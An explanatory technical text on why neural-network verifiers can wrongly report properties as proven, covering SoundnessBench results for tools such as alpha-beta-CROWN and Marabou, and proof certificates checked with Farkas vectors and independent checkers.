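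A verifier can wrongly return UNSAT if it fails to check part of the input region. For example, the only violations of P2 (y is at most 0.4) on [−0.4, 1] lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If a verifier splits this region at zero, proves P2 on the left piece, and loses the right piece through a bookkeeping bug, its list of open pieces will be empty and it will return UNSAT.

A wrong bound has the same effect. On [0.5, 1], the small network computes y = a − 2c. A correct upper bound uses the largest a and the smallest c, which gives 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 and doesn't settle whether P2 holds. A program that used the largest c by mistake would calculate 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 and report that P2 holds, although y is 0.5 at x = 0.5.

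Rounding inside the verifier can produce a false UNSAT even if the algorithm is correct. On the region [0, 0.40000001], the largest output is 0.40000001, slightly above P2's limit. A verifier that uses single precision and rounds to the nearest number stores both this output and the limit as about 0.400000006, so they compare as equal and it returns UNSAT. Outward rounding would prevent this error, which is separate from any rounding in the deployed network.

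Finally, an UNSAT result can be correct for a query that encodes the wrong property. The query for the handwritten 7 should join nine conditions with "or", one for each other digit, each stating that the digit scores at least as high as 7. If someone writes "and" instead, the verifier searches for an image on which all nine score at least as high as 7. UNSAT then means only that at least one other digit scores lower than 7 on every image in the region. The network could still label all of those images a 1.

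### Why a second run proves little

Running the network on a reported counterexample can confirm a SAT result, but no single run can confirm an UNSAT result, which covers every input in the region. Running the verifier again covers the whole region but repeats any bug. In their paper on *SoundnessBench*, a set of test queries for verifiers, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran one version of αβ-CROWN with five random seeds on a network that triggered a bug. With every seed, the verifier wrongly returned UNSAT for every violated property they tested.

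A different verifier is a better check if it fails for different reasons. If two tools each gave wrong answers on 1% of queries, independently, both would be wrong on only one query in 10,000. But αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, and a bug in that library caused both to report the same ten false properties as proven. Comparing only these two tools would not have exposed those errors.

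Tools with separate code can also share a method or an external solver. Two programs that use the same incorrect formula for a relaxation will make the same mistake, even if different people wrote them.

Often there is no second proof to compare. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. No other participant found a counterexample to any of them. Zhou and colleagues recount that Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how it used an external solver. When other tools' searches for counterexamples are weak, their failure to find one is only weak evidence that a result is correct.

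### Hiding counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers on properties known to be false. The counterexamples have to be hard to find, because many verifiers search for them before attempting a proof. If the search succeeds, the verifier returns SAT and never runs the code that computes bounds.

The networks are small, with between 10 and 75 inputs and two possible labels. For each query, the procedure is:

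1. Choose a random input and label, and allow every input value to change by up to 0.2 or 0.5.
2. Choose a counterexample by changing every value by at least 98% of the permitted amount, which puts it near a corner of the region.
3. Train the network to give the wrong label at that point and the right label at the inputs that a search finds nearby.
4. Search again with stronger methods, and discard the query if they find a violation.

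The two training aims in step 3 conflict. Zhou and colleagues aim for the wrong label to lead by only 0.01, because a larger lead makes the counterexample easier to find. They also train on the results of the 300 most recent searches for each input, since training on only the latest one tends to undo earlier progress. In tests on one type of network in four settings, no counterexample stayed hidden when they used only the latest search. With 300, an average of 5.8 to 10 out of ten stayed hidden, depending on the setting.

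The final search uses gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points, with 5,000 steps from each, and other attacks. It missed 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. The benchmark also contains 260 queries without planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume every property is false.

A hidden violation can occupy a tiny part of the region. On one network with 25 inputs, the planted counterexamples were on average 0.00026 away from an input with the right label, while each input range was 1 wide. If a violating area extends only that far in every direction, it fills about one part in 10⁸² of the region, and random tests would almost certainly miss it. SobolBox relies on sampling, so its UNSAT answers could miss a violation this small. Its developer calls them "high-confidence" but unsound.

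### Which verifiers failed

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, some in more than one version, with a limit of 100 seconds per query. Converting their percentages into counts gives:

| Verifier | Queries with a hidden counterexample | False UNSAT answers | Type of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 | Average pooling |
| αβ-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 | Average pooling |
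| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 4 | Average pooling |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | Tanh and vision transformer |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou have fewer queries because they don't support the vision transformers.

The percentages vary greatly by network. The 2023 version of Marabou returned UNSAT on all ten false properties of one network with tanh activations, and on 19 of the 20 for the vision transformers. On the 137 queries for ordinary ReLU networks without pooling, no verifier gave a false UNSAT.

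An average-pooling layer replaces each small patch of an image with its average. The auto_LiRPA library computed wrong bounds without any warning when neighbouring patches overlapped, because its code was written for patches that never overlap. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its interaction with Gurobi, an external optimisation program, but the exact cause is unknown.

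A tool may make no false UNSAT claims because it rarely answers UNSAT at all. PyRAT and both versions of Marabou made no false claims about average-pooling networks, but they also proved none of the 40 queries without planted counterexamples on those networks. On the networks with one convolutional layer and no pooling, αβ-CROWN proved 45% of the queries without planted counterexamples and made no false claim on the 36 with them. This is better evidence that its UNSAT results can be trusted, though only for this type of network.

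Zhou and colleagues also deliberately added bugs to αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one experiment, the verifiers discarded a random share of the new subproblems in every round of branch and bound. The benchmark exposed this bug only when the share reached 38% to 45%, depending on the network. Splitting doubles the number of subproblems, so a verifier that discards a third of them still has more after each round than before. It probably runs out of time instead of reaching UNSAT, and the bug stays hidden. A clean score on the benchmark therefore doesn't rule out a serious error.

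### Using formulas with known answers

The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark instead turns 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas into ReLU networks, so the correct answer to each query is known from its formula.

One simple way to do this is to give the network an input between 0 and 1 for each logical variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The condition "p or q" then becomes the penalty

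ReLU(1 − p − q),

which is 1 if both are false and 0 if at least one is true. To discourage values between 0 and 1, the network adds x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. This is zero only at 0 and 1. The sum of all penalties can reach zero only if the inputs describe an assignment that makes the formula true. The property "the sum is always positive" is therefore false exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

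The satisfiable half of the formulas can expose false UNSAT answers, and the other half can expose false alarms. But a satisfiable formula tests a verifier's proof code only if the verifier's preliminary search misses the violation.

### Checking a proof instead of trusting the verifier

A proof certificate gives evidence for a particular UNSAT result, beyond what benchmarks show about the tool in general. The verifier records its proof as it works, and a separate program checks it. The checker doesn't have to find the proof, so it can be much simpler than the verifier.

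The basic step is to show that some linear inequalities have no common solution. Take 2x ≤ 1 and 3x ≥ 2, and rewrite the second as −3x ≤ −2. Multiplying the first by 3 and the second by 2 gives

6x ≤ 3 and −6x ≤ −4.

Multiplying the two inequalities by 3 and 2 and adding the results gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no x satisfies both. The list of multipliers, called a Farkas vector, is the certificate. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution.

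*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a checker that applies three tests to these vectors. It rejects the certificate if any multiplier is negative, if the variables do not cancel, or if the number left on the right-hand side is not negative. All the numbers are fractions, so the checker can calculate without rounding. The solver that finds the multipliers can use floating-point arithmetic, because the checker accepts only multipliers that pass the tests exactly.

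### A certificate for P1

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the certificate also records how the verifier split the problem into cases. For P1, one split on neuron a is enough, so the certificate is a tree with two leaves, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, each with its own Farkas vector.

In the first leaf, a = x. To look for a violation, the verifier assumes that y = x + b − 2c − 2d is at least 0.75. The following inequalities contradict each other:

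| Inequality | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| x − c ≤ 0.5 | c is at least its input, x − 0.5 | 1 |
| −c ≤ 0 | c is never negative | 1 |
| b ≤ 0 | The input of b is −x, which is not positive here | 1 |
| −d ≤ 0 | d is never negative | 2 |
| −x − b + 2c + 2d ≤ −0.75 | Assumed violation | 1 |

After multiplication, the left sides add up to zero and the right sides to −0.25. This gives 0 ≤ −0.25, which is impossible, so the leaf contains no violation. The other leaf works the same way, with a and b swapped and c and d swapped.

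The checker must then confirm three things about the whole tree, which correspond to the three premises of the UNSAT argument. Each inequality must come from the query, from a split, or from a valid rule about ReLUs. Both sides of every split must be present, so that no piece is missing. Every leaf must end in a contradiction.

Gokavarapu also defines certificates that prove a bound instead of a contradiction. With the same multipliers, the first four rows of the table add up to y ≤ 0.5. A verifier can record such a bound and use it later. The paper also proves that any contradiction among inequalities in d variables can be shown with at most d + 1 of them. The leaf above has four variables and uses five inequalities, the maximum. A large network has many more variables, but the result still lets a verifier omit most of the inequalities from each leaf.

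### Making certificates smaller

Marabou can produce certificates that contain a tree of splits and Farkas vectors. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, explain that each vector combines the network's equations into one. The checker then replaces each variable with the bound that makes the left side largest. If the total is still below zero, the equation has no solution within the bounds.

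These certificates also contain *lemmas*, each of which records a bound that follows from another bound through a ReLU. In the first leaf for P1, x ≥ 0 implies that the inputs of b and d are not positive, so a verifier might record the lemmas b ≤ 0 and d ≤ 0. The Farkas vector uses b ≤ 0, but the only bound it uses on d is d ≥ 0, so deleting the lemma d ≤ 0 does not affect the proof.

Isac and colleagues first trace which lemmas each contradiction uses, directly or through other lemmas, and delete the rest. They then look for lemmas that a proof uses but doesn't need. The leaf above ends with −0.25, and the contradiction holds as long as this total stays negative. Replacing the lemma b ≤ 0 with the original bound b ≤ 1 would raise the total to 0.75, so the lemma is needed. If the original bound had been b ≤ 0.2, the total would have risen only to −0.05, and the lemma could be deleted.

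The table shows the averages for one version of their method. Proof size is the number of leaves and lemmas, each of which has its own vector.

| Benchmark | Proof size before | After | Checking time before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| Control-system certificates | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| MNIST digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
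| Wine classification | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| Sentence classification | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

Proof certificates can be very large even for small networks. The ACAS Xu networks have about 300 neurons, yet their average proof contained more than 300,000 vectors. Checking a proof can also take longer than verification. On the MNIST network, with seven layers of 250 neurons, checking originally took 1,633 seconds and verification took 1,278.

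Proof minimisation usually slows the verifier down a little, but it can increase the number of queries solved. On ACAS Xu, the original version ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of 180 queries and proved 82 properties. Deleting unused lemmas eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of properties proved to 107. The second minimisation step made the proofs smaller still, but that version proved slightly fewer properties (104).

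### An independent checker

Those tests used Marabou's own checker. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combined Marabou with a conventional satisfiability solver to produce proofs in Alethe, a standard format that other solvers also use. A separate program, Carcara, can then check these proofs. Carcara uses unlimited-precision arithmetic and has much less code than the verifier, although nobody has formally verified it.

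These are the results for the version without parallel processing:

| Benchmark | UNSAT answers | Valid proof | Proof with holes | Invalid proof | No proof | Average checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 503 s |
| Control-system certificates | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 45 s |
| Sentence classification | 246 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 67 s |
| MNIST digits | 209 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 18 s |

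A hole is a step that the proof leaves unjustified. Marabou tests each vector before recording it, and it leaves a hole if the test fails, usually because of unstable arithmetic. Another solver can then try to settle that part of the region.

In one query, PICID returned UNSAT although Marabou had found a violation. The proof contained holes at the pieces where the error could have occurred, so a user who read the checking report would have known not to rely on the result. Carcara rejected two other proofs on the same benchmark. An invalid proof means only that the recorded argument fails to establish the property, which may still be true.

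Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of the proofs were valid (500 of 504 in the table). But PICID gave 558 UNSAT answers, so only about 90% of them had a valid proof. Most of the others were queries that Marabou settled during preprocessing, before it started recording a proof.

Faster verifiers are harder to check. NeuralSAT answered all 180 ACAS Xu queries, while this version of PICID answered 137. But the checker confirmed proofs for only 58 of NeuralSAT's 135 UNSAT answers. It ran out of time or memory on 22, and the other 55 had no proof. Checking took 2,816 seconds on average, compared with 76 for verification. NeuralSAT's proofs leave out many details, so the checker has to fill them in by repeatedly calling an optimisation program that uses floating-point arithmetic, which reintroduces one of the risks that certificates are meant to remove.

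### Certificates for a simplified network

Merging neurons makes verification easier, but a proof about the smaller network applies to the original only if the smaller network over-approximates it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* therefore proposes a certificate that combines a proof of the property for the smaller network with a proof that UNSAT for the smaller network implies UNSAT for the original.

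The second part works layer by layer. Suppose a verifier replaces c and d in the small network with an interval added to the output. The checker confirms that the inputs of c and d are at most 0.5, so both neurons lie between 0 and 0.5. Each has an outgoing weight of −2, so it contributes between −1 and 0 to the output. Together they contribute between −2 and 0, so the added interval must contain [−2, 0]. The checker also confirms that the weights for a and b are unchanged. If these checks pass, every output of the original network is also a possible output of the new one.

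The verifier can search for an answer with any tool, without recording anything, and produce the two proofs only after it gets UNSAT on the smaller network. If either proof fails, it refines the network and tries again. The 2025 paper predicts shorter proofs because the networks are smaller, but it leaves implementation and measurements to future work. Refinement may also restore most of the neurons, in which case the proofs would be little shorter.

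### What a certificate leaves unproved

A valid certificate proves that a particular set of constraints has no solution, but not that those constraints correctly describe the network in the user's file. PICID's proofs start after preprocessing, when Marabou has already translated the network and the property into equations and bounds. If the translation leaves out a layer or uses the wrong limit, Carcara will still accept a correct proof that the resulting constraints have no solution.

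A checker also cannot detect that the user asked the wrong question. In the handwritten-7 example with "and" in place of "or", a certificate could correctly prove that 7 never comes last. If someone mistakenly enters an empty input range, such as 0.6 ≤ x ≤ 0.4, no input satisfies it, and every property has a valid certificate. Such a proof may use only the input range, which is easy to notice by looking at the inequalities with nonzero multipliers.

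The certificate also applies only to the mathematical network. Current verifiers assume an ideal implementation, as Isac and colleagues point out in their work on minimisation, so exact arithmetic in the checker does not account for rounding in the deployed program.

The checker could also contain an error. According to the PICID paper, only one checker for neural-network proofs has been formally verified, and it works only on small networks because it does not support basic optimisations that verifiers use. Another option is to prove the entire verifier correct, which would make certificates unnecessary. The same paper mentions Rocq-NN-Roll, a formally verified tool from 2026 that can handle only networks with a few neurons.

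Users can test some of what the certificate does not cover by running the same query with a stricter limit. If a tool returns UNSAT for P1, replacing 0.75 with 0.4 in the query should produce SAT and an input that replay confirms. If the tool still returns UNSAT, the query or the tool is wrong. For the handwritten 7, users can instead enlarge the region until it contains an image that the network is known to label a 1. The correct query must then be SAT, but the version with "and" may well remain UNSAT.
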